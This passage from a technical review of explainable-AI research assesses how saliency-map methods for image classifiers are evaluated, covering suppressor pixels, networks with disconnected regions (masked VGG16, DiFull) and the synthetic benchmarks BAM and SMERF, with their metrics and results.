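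The methods that assign zero to the suppressor all use statistics of the training data as well as the model. One method replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. This covariance is 1 for the animal pixel and 0 for the bicycle pixel, where it is the covariance of $\eta$ and $z$. PatternAttribution extends this idea to deep networks. It works in the linear case, but Sixt and colleagues found that in deep networks it is one of the rules whose maps become insensitive to the class.

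Researchers disagree about whether crediting a suppressor is an error. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a non-zero score should imply that the input is statistically associated with the label, and that most practical uses of these methods assume it does. A radiologist who sees a map highlight tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a good model. In a hiring model, a high score for sex may mean that the model discriminates, or that it subtracts the influence of sex from some other input. The paper lists lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the target as possible suppressors in images, so the argument may also apply to ordinary cluttered photographs.

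Draelos and Carin's view of explanation leads to the opposite answer, although they do not discuss suppressors. They think an explanation should show the locations the model used, even outside the object, such as the tracks if the model recognises trains by their tracks. By that standard, the bicycle belongs on the map. Haufe and colleagues agree that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses, but they reply that no single map can also show a regulator or a doctor why the model uses those inputs.

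Much of the disagreement is about what counts as changing the bicycle. If someone dims the lamp in the room, both pixels get darker by the same amount and $x_1 - x_2$ stays the same. In that sense the output does not depend on the lighting, and Haufe and colleagues use such examples to question whether the model "uses" the suppressor. If someone edits the photograph so that only the bicycle gets darker, the output changes. Methods that use only the network and the image can describe only the effect of this kind of edit.

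Crediting the bicycle is correct when the map is used to check what a classifier does with a given image. A map that left the bicycle out would hide that the classifier can fail when the bicycle is in the shade and the dog is in the sun. But inferring that the bicycle is evidence about the animal would be a mistake. It is hard to say how often this matters on photographs. The formulas cover two inputs and a linear model, and *Scrutinizing XAI* calls the practical effect hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields.

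The map does not show whether the bicycle is a suppressor or a shortcut, which the model uses because it has learned that dogs and bicycles go together. The training data can be used to tell them apart roughly. If bicycles are more common in pictures of dogs than in other pictures, the model may be using a shortcut, and training on images without that association should weaken it. If they are equally common in both, a suppressor is more likely, and a model that can no longer use the bicycle will probably be less accurate.

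## Experiments in which the object cannot affect the output

It is hard to find out whether a bicycle in the image affects an ordinary classifier's "dog" logit. Some researchers avoid this problem by removing every path from one part of the image to the output. Anything a saliency map highlights in that part is then a false positive, and nobody has to judge what a sensible map would look like.

### A classifier that ignores the bottom of the image

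Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16, an older network with five blocks of convolutional layers followed by three dense layers, so that the lower part of the image could not affect the output. The first dense layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so it can weight the top and bottom of an image differently. They removed the last pooling step, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and set this layer's weights for the bottom nine rows to zero. They kept those weights at zero while training the network on ImageNet.

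The mask covers 64 per cent of the cells but a much smaller part of the image, because a cell responds to pixels up to 90 rows beyond its own square. The fifth row of cells, the lowest that the dense layer uses, responds to pixels down to row 170 of 224. Only the 54 rows below that, 24 per cent of the image, cannot affect the output.

The masked network classified 66.5 per cent of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the mask. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.0 per cent of photographs with the mask and 90.4 per cent without it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss in accuracy is small because the subject of an ImageNet photograph is usually in the centre. The network was trained with the mask in place, so odd saliency maps can't be the result of changing the model after training.

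The test used two image sets, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. Every image has one animal in the unseen strip and another of the same class above it. In STACK-MIX, the bottom 54 rows of one photograph sit under the top 170 rows of another. Because the seam is obvious, STACK-GEN instead uses images from DALL·E 3, an image generator, prompted for photos of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind. These images were cropped so that the lower animal was mostly in the strip.

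They computed each map for the class that the network predicted, enlarged it to the size of the image and measured

$$\mu(M) = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert M \rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. This is not the share of the map's heat that lies in the strip. A map with the same value everywhere has 24 per cent of its heat there, but its $\mu$ is $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 0.49. The table gives $\mu$ times 100, with standard deviations across images. The last column is the average of $\mu^2$, worked out from the mean and the standard deviation.

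| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN | Share of squared attribution in the strip (STACK-MIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 | 31% |
| Even map, for comparison | 49.1 | 49.1 | 24% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 | 11% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 | 9% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 | 6% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 | 7% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 | 5% |
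| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 | 5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0% |

The first version of the study had seven methods, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues added Opti-CAM later.

Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 per cent is not the share of its heat that falls on the unseen strip, because maps with different shares can get about the same score. One such map has a constant value above the strip and 41 per cent of that value within it, which puts 12 per cent of its heat in the strip. In another, the heat above the strip fills only a tenth of that area and the whole strip is 13 per cent as bright, which puts 29 per cent of the heat in the strip. The score also does not distinguish between a faint glow over the whole strip and a smaller, brighter spot.

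Seven of the eight methods mark the strip, and all seven apply a single coefficient to each whole feature map. HiResCAM, which weights each cell separately, leaves the strip blank. EigenCAM is the only method that does worse than an even map. It displays the dominant pattern in the feature maps and uses neither the class score nor the dense layers, so it does not take into account which cells the dense layer uses. The other six score well below 49, so their maps favour the visible part of the image. With 100 images per set, the averages are uncertain by about one point, so the order of the four methods between 19 and 24 means little.

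HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but its map also blanks pixels that the network can use. The map is zero for all nine masked rows of cells, which after enlargement cover pixel rows 89 to 224, or 61 per cent of the image. The network can use everything down to row 170, so if its prediction depended on an object between rows 89 and 170, the HiResCAM map would show nothing there. The test can't detect this error because it counts only attribution inside the strip.

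The heat that the other methods put in the strip may not come from the second animal either, because the cells displayed over the strip also respond to pixels up to 90 rows higher, where the first animal is. Marking these cells is wrong whatever the source of the heat, since the dense layer doesn't use them. The experiment does not show how much of the heat the second animal caused, but repeating it with an empty strip would.

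### Grids with a separate output for each photograph

A second design avoids this ambiguity by processing the objects separately. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduced this design as DiFull ("fully disconnected") and tested it on two networks. Rao and colleagues later extended the tests to seven convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152.

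DiFull uses a 2 by 2 grid of photographs that the network classifies individually with at least 99 per cent confidence. Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately, and its own copy of the output layers, called a head, receives only that photograph's feature maps. The saliency method then explains the score from one head with a map of the whole grid. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, so the grid might have a dog in each of these corners and a bicycle and a teapot in the other two. If the map explains the score from the first dog's head, any attribution to the second dog is a false positive.

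Rao and colleagues made 1,000 such grids and explained both repeated photographs in each, which gave 2,000 maps per method. They scored the maps by attribution share, so a perfect map gets 1 and a map that spreads attribution evenly gets 0.25. They published box plots of the scores and averages of many maps.

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class when applied to the last convolutional layer, as they normally are. A method that divided its heat equally between the two dogs and gave none to the bicycle and the teapot would score 0.5. Layer-CAM, which weights each cell separately like HiResCAM, highlighted only the right dog. The first four methods did much worse when applied to the input, and highlighted edges in all four photographs.

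The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients were all nearly perfect. The small losses came from enlarging the maps of later layers, which spreads some attribution across the border between photographs. Rao and colleagues smoothed the maps of integrated gradients over windows up to 257 pixels wide, which made them easier to read but likewise spread some attribution into the neighbouring photographs.

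Occlusion was also close to perfect at the input, where the patch measured 16 by 16 pixels on a 448 by 448 grid. It did slightly worse at later layers because the patch there is large compared with the feature map. If a patch covers part of the dog and part of the bicycle, occlusion attributes the drop in the score to both.

RISE was unreliable. With 1,000 random masks, its maps concentrated on the right photograph for about half of the grids and were noisy for the rest. Using 6,000 masks in some of the experiments gave similar results, so a shortage of masks is probably not the main cause. RISE's score may also be low partly because the attribution share counts the average level that RISE gives a disconnected photograph as false attribution.

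Rao and colleagues concede that DiFull is artificial, so they added a second setting, DiPart. The whole grid goes through the convolutional layers together, as in normal use, but each head still receives only the cells that correspond to its own photograph. A cell near the edge of the dog photograph now also responds to pixels of the bicycle, so a little attribution just across the border may be correct. The results hardly changed. Gradient methods marked a narrow zone around the target photograph, and the CAM methods again marked both dogs.

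### Why gradient methods and occlusion pass

The near-perfect scores of the gradient methods are weak evidence that their maps are good. Cutting a connection sets the gradient along it to zero, so a method that sends a signal back through the network assigns no attribution to the disconnected photograph. Guided backpropagation passes for this reason, although its maps for "cat" and "dog" were almost identical on an uncut network. A method that passes DiFull may still highlight a bicycle on the "dog" map when the bicycle is connected to the dog logit. Rao and colleagues call the test a coarse sanity check that a faithful method must pass, and note that it cannot be used to evaluate the attribution inside the target photograph.

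LRP passed too, but Rao and colleagues could make it fail without changing any of the network's outputs. They inserted a linear layer with two extra units. One sums the activations from the disconnected photographs, the other computes the negative of that sum, and the two cancel in the next layer. Suppose the dog contributes 5 to a unit in that next layer and the extra units contribute 100 and −100, so the total is still 5. The $z^+$ rule ignores negative contributions, so it assigns 100/105, or 95 per cent, of the unit's relevance to the disconnected photographs. On VGG19, the change moved nearly all of the relevance to the disconnected photographs.

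In the rewritten network, the bicycle has two routes to the dog logit, but their contributions always cancel, so the bicycle is unused rather than disconnected. The gradient is still zero because the routes cancel there too. LRP with the $z^+$ rule handled the disconnected bicycle correctly but failed on the unused one, even though both networks give the same output for every image. Training is unlikely to produce exact cancellation, but partial cancellation is common in trained networks.

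Occlusion passes because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the score. In a connected network, the covering colour may itself affect the score. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with convolutional networks whose weights they set by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours and picks the most frequent colour. The dark grey background, with the value 20 in each colour channel, adds nothing to any score. They could also make the network respond unpredictably to colours it was not built for, much as trained networks do with unfamiliar images.

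A method passed if its $F_1$ score was at least 0.5. This score combines how much of the map lies on pixels the network uses with how many of those pixels the map covers. Occlusion and integrated gradients passed when they used the exact background grey as their reference colour, and failed when they used black. The two colours look nearly the same to a person, but the network was not built for black, which probably explains why the choice mattered. Grad-CAM, which fails on DiFull, passed here for the pixels that support the class, although enlarging its maps blurred them. Whether a method passes evidently depends a lot on how the experimenters made the object irrelevant.

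### How far Grad-CAM's failure carries over

The masked VGG16 and DiFull both use a second object of the target class, which is the hardest case for Grad-CAM. The feature maps that support "dog" respond to dogs anywhere in the image, so a coefficient based on the first dog also highlights the second. In DiFull, Grad-CAM's attribution fell mainly on the two photographs of the repeated class and less on the other two. A disconnected bicycle would probably get less false attribution than a disconnected dog, unless it activated the same feature maps.

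In an ordinary network, a second dog usually raises the dog logit, and a map that marks both dogs is then correct. For ResNets, the cut causes Grad-CAM's failure in DiFull. An uncut ResNet averages each feature map over all positions, so Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same map as HiResCAM. DiFull replaces this average with one over a single photograph. This is like changing the two-cell network from averaging both cells to reading only the dog's cell, which makes the same Grad-CAM map wrong. The ResNet152 results therefore do not show that Grad-CAM marks unused cells in the ResNets that people use.

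The evidence is more relevant to networks like VGG16, whose dense layers can weight the same feature differently at different positions. Such a network could learn to ignore the edge of the image, and Grad-CAM would then make the same kind of error without any cut. Rao and colleagues point out that their findings may matter in practice when a model relies on one fixed region. The size of the error would depend on how unequal the learned weights are, and the masked VGG16 is an extreme case because an entire block of its weights is exactly zero.

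There is little evidence of this kind for newer architectures. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) presents the original study again, with the same network, the same 200 images and the same scores. The original study left larger image sets and an extension of the theory to ResNet-like networks and other CAM methods, such as Layer-CAM, for future work. DiFull and DiPart already cover ResNets and Layer-CAM experimentally, but none of these experiments includes a vision transformer. Separate classification heads would not be enough to disconnect an object in a transformer, because attention can carry information about the bicycle to the dog's position in earlier layers. An experimenter would have to block attention between the two objects in every layer.

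## Experiments in which the model was trained not to need the object

Cutting connections guarantees that an object cannot affect the output, but it produces a network that nobody would otherwise use. Several benchmarks leave the network intact and instead choose training data in which the object does not help predict the label. The network may still use the object, so experimenters have to check how much it affects the output before concluding that a map is wrong to highlight it.

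### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019) pasted cut-out objects into photographs of places to make a benchmark called *BIM*, which they renamed BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods) when they revised the study later that year. The objects come from COCO photographs, which include an exact outline for every object, and the scenes come from the MiniPlaces collection. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the size of the scene and pasted it at a random position. With ten object classes and ten scene classes, they made 100,000 images, in which every object class is equally common in every scene class.

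Each image has an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train two classifiers. An image of a dog pasted into a bedroom has the label "dog" for the object model and "bedroom" for the scene model. Both models are ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and Yang and Kim fine-tuned all their layers on 90 per cent of the new images. Dogs appear as often in bedrooms as in bamboo forests, so the presence of a dog gives the scene model no information about the scene.

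Yang and Kim checked whether the scene model needed the objects. In the first version of the study, it classified 94.0 per cent of the images correctly with the objects and 93.6 per cent without them, and 98.3 per cent of its correct predictions stayed correct. When they kept the object and replaced the scene with grey, accuracy fell to 9.8 per cent, about chance for ten classes. In the revised version, removing the objects raised accuracy from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. It also raised the model's confidence in most of the images it classified correctly. The text gives this share as 86.7 per cent, but the table appears to list that figure for the object model and 79.5 per cent for the scene model.

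The dog does not help the scene model, but it isn't quite unused either, since removing it raises the model's confidence. This is probably because the pasted dog hides part of the bedroom, so removing it uncovers more evidence for "bedroom". The experiment cannot separate the effect of the dog's pixels from the effect of what they cover.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Yang and Kim compared the outputs with and without the object by their KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When both predictions were correct, the median was about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. Even a divergence this small can accompany a substantial change in the logits, because probabilities close to 1 hardly move when the logits do. For example, suppose there are ten classes and the correct logit leads each of the others by 20 with the dog and by 25 without it. The divergence, if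 computed on softmax probabilities, is about $7 \times 10^{-8}$, even though the dog reduces the lead by a fifth.

Yang and Kim also varied the dog's importance by training scene models on images in which only some scene classes contained dogs. When only bamboo forests had a dog, the model used it as a shortcut, and removing it from the test images lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. As more scene classes had dogs, the model relied on them less to recognise a bamboo forest, so a good method should give the dog correspondingly less attribution.

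### Three measures of false attribution

All three BAM measures start from the average attribution per pixel on an object. If $I$ is a mask with the value 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $e_i(f,x)$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ for model $f$ and image $x$, the average is

$$g(f,x) = \frac{\sum_i I_i \, e_i(f,x)}{\sum_i I_i}.$$

Yang and Kim used only positive attribution, scaled every map to values between 0 and 1, and calculated the measures on correctly classified images.

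The *model contrast score* compares the two models on the same images. With $G$ as the average of $g$ over the images, $f_o$ as the object model and $f_s$ as the scene model, it is

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_o) - G(f_s).$$

If a method gives the pixels of pasted objects an average value of 0.6 under the object model and 0.2 under the scene model, its score is the difference, 0.4. Using a difference avoids the problem that 0.3 may be a high value for one method and a low value for another. But a method with averages of 0.9 and 0.5 also scores 0.4, although its maps for the scene model still give the object quite high values.

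The *input dependence rate* uses only the scene model. Let $x_{+}$ be an image with a pasted object and $x_{-}$ the same scene without it. The rate is the share of image pairs in which the region gets less attribution when the object is there:

$$\mathrm{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[g(f_s, x_{+}^{(n)}) < g(f_s, x_{-}^{(n)})\big].$$

A random method gets an IDR of about 50 per cent. Yang and Kim treat $1 - \mathrm{IDR}$ as a false positive rate. This is too strict when the object covers a blank wall, because a correct method may give the wall no attribution to begin with, so the object can't lower it. It can also be too lenient. If the dog gets an attribution of 0.29 and the piece of bedroom behind it gets 0.30, the method passes on that image, although a user would still see a highlighted dog.

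The *input independence rate* tests whether a map stays the same when the output does. For this, Yang and Kim made patches that leave the logits nearly unchanged. Starting from a picture of a dog, they used gradient descent to find the patch $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert^2 - \eta_1 \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \mathcal{R}.$$

The first term keeps the logits where they were, and the second keeps the patch from fading to nothing. $\mathcal{R}$ penalises impossible pixel values and changes outside the patch. In their example the dog is plainly visible, yet the logits differ by only 0.2, against a norm of 31.9 for the whole set of logits. The measure is the share of images in which the patch changes the attribution of its region by less than a threshold $t$:

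$$\mathrm{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|g(f, x^{(n)}+\delta^{(n)}) - g(f, x^{(n)})|}{g(f, x^{(n)})} < t\right].$$

Yang and Kim set $t$ to 10 per cent because they could see larger changes on some maps. The change is relative, so a region that goes from 0.02 to 0.03 fails by a wide margin even if it stays dark.

A map with the same value at every pixel has an input independence rate of 100 per cent because it never changes. Its model contrast score is 0, and so is its input dependence rate, because the region never gets less attribution than before. A method has to do well on all three measures for its results to be meaningful.

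### How the methods ranked

| Measure | What changes | Best results | Weak results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model contrast score | The model, from object labels to scene labels | TCAV, then Grad-CAM, then SmoothGrad | The plain gradient; guided backpropagation |
| Input dependence rate | The pasted object is present or absent | Grad-CAM and the plain gradient | All other methods scored lower |
| Input independence rate | The optimised patch is present or absent | Grad-CAM and the plain gradient | Most others raised attribution to the patch by more than 10 per cent in over 80 per cent of images |

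TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept such as "dog" across many images. It does not produce a saliency map, so only the model contrast score applies to it. As more scene classes contained dogs, attribution to the dog followed its importance most closely in TCAV and Grad-CAM. Attribution changed least in guided backpropagation, and the edges of the dog stayed visible in its maps throughout.

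Grad-CAM did well in BAM partly because the networks were ResNets, where using one coefficient per feature map does no harm at the last convolutional layer. Its rank there is therefore not evidence of how well it would do on a VGG network.

The plain gradient rarely increased attribution when a dog or a patch appeared, but these two good results are harder to interpret because it also distinguished poorly between the model that relies on the dog and the model that doesn't. SmoothGrad separated the two models better, but did worse than the plain gradient on the other two measures.

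Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both clearly highlighted the dog-like patch. Yang and Kim attribute the integrated gradients result to multiplication by the input, an explanation that agrees with the two-pixel example. They also question the common practice of multiplying maps by the image for display. The error of integrated gradients may be smaller than it appears by their measure. The patch hardly changes the class score, so by completeness, any increases in attribution in the patch must be offset by decreases somewhere in the map, perhaps within the patch itself. Yang and Kim dropped the negative values, so they could not have detected this. Their result still applies to heatmaps that show only positive values.

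### Synthetic images with a known rule

Each BAM image has one relevant region and one irrelevant region. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) aims to test models that combine several objects, because a classifier for baseball bats might use the batter and the glove instead of the bat. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64 by 64 pixel images with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4 pixels).

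These objects can be present or absent in twelve combinations. For each of seven rules, Kim and colleagues labelled the combinations according to the rule, trained a small convolutional network on them and tested it on new images of each combination. The table shows what each rule implies for an image with a large box and the letter B but no small box.

| Rule | Correct label | Relevant object |
|---|---|---|
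| 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 1 | Large box |
| 1 for B, 0 for A | 1 | Letter |
| 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 0 | None |
| With a small box, the large box decides; without it, the letter does | 1 | Letter |
| With a large box, the small box decides; without it, the letter does | 0 | Large box |
| With a small box, the letter decides; without it, the large box does | 1 | Large box |
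| With a large box, the letter decides; without it, the small box does | 1 | Large box and letter |

Kim and colleagues call the first two rules simple reasoning, which relies on one object, and the other five complex reasoning. For a given image, the correct map depends only on the model, so two models can have opposite correct maps. The networks for the simple rules made no errors on the test images. For the complex rules, accuracy was usually above 95 per cent but fell to 90 per cent for one combination of objects, so those networks did not follow their rules perfectly.

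Kim and colleagues measure the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the relevant objects (the primary score) and on the irrelevant ones (the secondary score). The rest falls on the background. A method succeeds if the primary score is above 0.5 and fails through wrong focus if the secondary score is higher than the primary. They preferred these scores to IoU, which leaves out everything below its threshold. In their example, every pixel has an attribution of 1 in the relevant object, 0.8 in the irrelevant object and 0.001 in the background, which gives a primary score of 0.75 and a secondary score of 0.24. For the IoU, they keep as many of the brightest pixels as the relevant object contains. These are exactly that object's pixels, so the IoU is 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the irrelevant one, even though the map highlights both.

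The shares can mislead because they depend on the size of the objects. If the model uses only the large box but the image also contains the small one, a map that highlights every pixel of both boxes equally puts 100/116, or 86 per cent, of its attribution on the large box and counts as a success. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the average attribution per pixel. Under the large-box rule, the relevant object always had the higher average. Under the letter rule, some methods occasionally gave the irrelevant boxes slightly more per pixel than the letter.

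### Results for simple and complex rules

With simple rules, most methods had an average primary score above 0.5 and a lower secondary score. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and its predecessor DeconvNet, which did not succeed for any combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. Only one method, a variant of DeepLIFT, succeeded for all such combinations under both simple rules.

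As the images contained more objects, the primary score fell and the secondary score rose, even though the rule stayed the same and the networks still followed it. The average does not show this effect. When a letter appeared next to the large box, every method moved some attribution from the box to the letter. A user who tests a method on pictures of single objects will therefore overestimate how well it works on crowded ones.

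With complex rules, the primary score fell for all methods. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached 0.5 on average, Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) fell further, and the four weak methods still scored poorly. The secondary score came close to 0.5 in some cases. Only one method, an LRP variant, succeeded for every tested combination under a complex rule, and it did so only under the rule that requires both boxes. Kim and colleagues report on their poster that almost all methods put more attribution on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones in over half of the images. AlexNet and VGG16, two larger networks, showed the same decline from simple to complex rules.

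Maps from integrated gradients, one of the better methods in the study, highlighted almost every object in the image under every rule. A user with only these maps could not have told which of the seven rules the network had learned.

Part of the decline depends on what counts as a mistake. Under the fifth rule in the table, thirteen of the fifteen method variants had their lowest primary score on images with a large box and the letter B, and most of them gave the letter more attribution than the box. Kim and colleagues count the letter as irrelevant because changing it has no effect while the large box is there. But if the box is hidden, the letter decides the label. DeepSHAP approximates an average over partly hidden images, so it should give the letter a non-zero score. Integrated gradients fade the whole image in from black and may pass through images in which the box is too dim to affect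 the label. Neither explanation applies to the plain gradient, which describes only tiny changes to the actual image.

The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to use a saliency map to learn which object decided the label of a particular photograph, but it doesn't prove that all thirteen variants miscalculated the quantities they are defined to compute.

### Why the rankings differ, and what a real background does

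The plain gradient was among the best methods on two of the BAM measures but among the worst in SMERF. Integrated gradients did badly on BAM's patch and fairly well in SMERF. SMERF's black background probably explains much of the difference. Methods that multiply by the input, and integrated gradients with a black baseline, assign exactly 0 to black pixels, so all of their attribution falls on the white objects. The plain gradient can spread its attribution over all 4,096 pixels, of which the large box fills 2.4 per cent. Its primary score is then low whether or not it favours the irrelevant object.

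Kim and colleagues expected the black background to make the tests easier for the methods, and they repeated them with photographs of baseball stadiums behind the same boxes and letters. The networks still classified between 93 and 99 per cent of the images correctly, depending on the rule. For each method, they looked at the combination of objects with the lowest primary score. On black backgrounds, a few methods stayed above 0.5 even for that combination under the large-box rule. On the stadiums, every method scored far below 0.5, even with simple rules. Complex rules lowered the scores further, but by less than they had on black backgrounds.

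Attribution on the stadium also lowers the primary score, so these low scores do not show that irrelevant boxes and letters received more attribution than before. Kim and colleagues explain the drop as noise from the background. Backgrounds of random coloured pixels lowered the scores less than the stadium did, so the structure of a real scene seems to attract more attribution than non-black pixels alone.

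Kim and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to alter the prediction. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did better on simple rules with these networks than with ordinary ones, but all methods still got worse on complex rules.

### Labels that depend on an added mark

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth and colleagues changed the labels of an existing dataset so that the content of the photographs no longer predicted them. They then added a feature to the images that did predict the labels. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the dog became the irrelevant object and a small added mark determined the label.

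The advantage of this design is that accuracy limits how much the model can depend on the object. Suppose an experimenter labels photographs of dogs 0 or 1 by tossing a coin and puts a watermark on those labelled 1. On new images, a model that ignores the watermark is right half the time. If the model ignores it in a fraction $q$ of the images, its accuracy cannot exceed $(1-q) + q/2$. An accuracy of 95 per cent therefore means that $q$ is at most 10 per cent. In the other images the watermark must affect the model's output, so a map that highlights only the dog is wrong.

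The limit applies only to new images. A large network can memorise random labels, so it may well use the dog to recognise a photograph from its training set. High accuracy also doesn't show that the dog has no effect on the logit, because the dog could shift the logit a little without changing the predicted label. In a picture labelled 0, the evidence is the absence of a watermark, so a map has no particular place to highlight.

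The study examined saliency maps and two types of explanation used for text. Zhou told MIT News that the methods often highlighted something other than the feature the model was using. He argued that someone who wants to use a map to show that a model works correctly should first make sure that the method itself works correctly. Kim and colleagues regard the study as complementary to theirs because it covers many ways of altering an image but only models that depend on a single artificial feature.

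### How far the results carry over to photographs

A dog pasted into a bedroom often looks absurd. Yang and Kim reply that this does not matter, because the object's pixels only mark a region. This is mostly right for the trained networks, since they were trained on 90,000 such images, in which pasted dogs were as normal as bedrooms. The control images are more unusual for them, because the scene model was never trained on a scene without a pasted object, and the object model was never trained on an object on plain grey. Both networks kept their accuracy on these images, but that does not guarantee that attribution was normal as well.

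A more serious problem with the optimised patch is that gradient descent found it by searching for pixels whose effects on the logits cancel, whereas ordinary objects, such as a bicycle, are not selected this way. *BAM*, the PyPI page for the benchmark's code, also describes the model in this test as trained on scenes without any pasted objects, so it had no chance to learn that dogs are irrelevant. The failures on over 80 per cent of the images show that most methods can be fooled by a visible dog that does not change the output, but not how often a real object would do the same. The pasted objects are better evidence on that.

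Pasted objects, however, have low rather than zero importance. In the first version of BAM, removing the object overturned 1.7 per cent of the scene model's correct predictions. A saliency map that faintly highlights a pasted dog could therefore be correct, and only a comparison can show an error. The model contrast score and the input dependence rate are comparisons, so they allow for a small real effect as long as the object matters less than what it is compared with. SMERF's scores count any attribution on an irrelevant object as misplaced. This is reasonable for the simple rules, where the networks were right on every test image, but less so where they were wrong in up to a tenth of cases.

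Zhang and colleagues object to using trained networks in general. They trained a network on synthetic images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both supposed to determine the label. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training images while using only the objects at the edge. If they had assumed that it used both, they would have penalised a correct saliency map for leaving out the centre. Even a network that uses a square may use only its corners. They therefore set the weights of their networks by hand.

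Their objection weakens claims about what a model uses more than claims about what it ignores. Yang and Kim removed the irrelevant objects and observed the output, and Kim and colleagues tested every combination of objects separately. If the label is the same with and without the letter, it doesn't matter here whether the network recognises the box by its corners. The effect on the logit remains uncertain, because the logit can change while the label stays the same.

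Yang and Kim concede that a method which does well on BAM may still fail on real photographs, but they argue that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Kim and colleagues similarly take their scores as a rough upper limit on performance in realistic settings. Zhang and colleagues give a stricter version of this argument. Suppose someone claims that a method is faithful for a whole class of models $\mathcal{F}$, meaning that its score $M$ reaches at least $\gamma$ for each of them. One model is enough to refute the claim:

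$$\exists f \in \mathcal{F}: \; M\big(A(f,D), f, D\big) < \gamma,$$

where $A$ is the method and $D$ the data. Passing the test with one model proves nothing about the others.

This logic is sound, but it only refutes the general claim. A method that fails an "easy" test may still work on a user's own model and photograph, because the test may differ from a photograph in more than difficulty. Grad-CAM fails on a VGG16 with masked weights but does well on an ordinary ResNet-50. A black background makes the test easier for integrated gradients but not for the plain gradient. The argument is most convincing when a method shows the same fault under different conditions. Guided backpropagation, for example, did badly in both benchmarks, and its insensitivity to the class also has a theoretical explanation.

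Later benchmarks have mostly tried to improve the ground truth. *FunnyBirds* (2023) replaces edited photographs with rendered pictures of artificial bird species, because masking pixels produces images unlike the training data and can make a model behave unexpectedly. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, address the same problem by training the model on images with deleted patches, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar when they test what a patch contributed. This training would also make BAM's comparison of scenes with and without objects cleaner. However, the results describe a model with this special training, which may use an object such as a bicycle differently from the model someone already has.

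*XAI-Units* (2025) returns to controlled models and pairs each with its own dataset, so that the correct attribution is known for behaviours such as interactions between features. This extends the approach of SMERF and the hand-set networks, where the hardest cases were also those in which one object determines whether another matters. The benchmark relies on synthetic data, and the paper refers readers to other work for tests on real data.

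## Images with several objects: grids, rendered scenes and photographs

Every object in an image can influence the score that a saliency map explains, unless the connections between that object's region and the score are cut. A map that highlights the bicycle when the target is "dog" may therefore be correct. Tests on images with several objects mostly measure how much attribution falls on the target, and they differ a lot in how well they rule out the possibility that the model used the other objects.

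### Grids of four photographs

Rao and colleagues ran the grid pointing game (GridPG) on the same networks as DiFull. Despite its name, GridPG scores a map by its attribution share, not its peak. They again made 2 by 2 grids of photographs that the network classified confidently one at a time, but these four photographs all belonged to different classes. The whole grid went through the uncut network. If the network is almost certain that one picture shows a dog and another a bicycle, the bicycle picture probably contains little evidence for "dog", so most of the positive attribution for "dog" should fall on the dog picture. A map that spreads positive attribution evenly across the grid scores 0.25.

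Rao and colleagues applied the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients to the pixels, using VGG19 and ResNet152. With the connections in place, these methods spread positive attribution almost evenly over the four pictures, so a viewer could hardly tell from the maps which one showed the dog. The same methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull, where the cut connections forced all attribution outside the target to zero.

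Most CAM methods did even worse at the pixel level. On VGG19, they highlighted edges in all four pictures, and their median scores were below 0.25. RISE localised well for about half of the grids, but its maps were noisy for the rest.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

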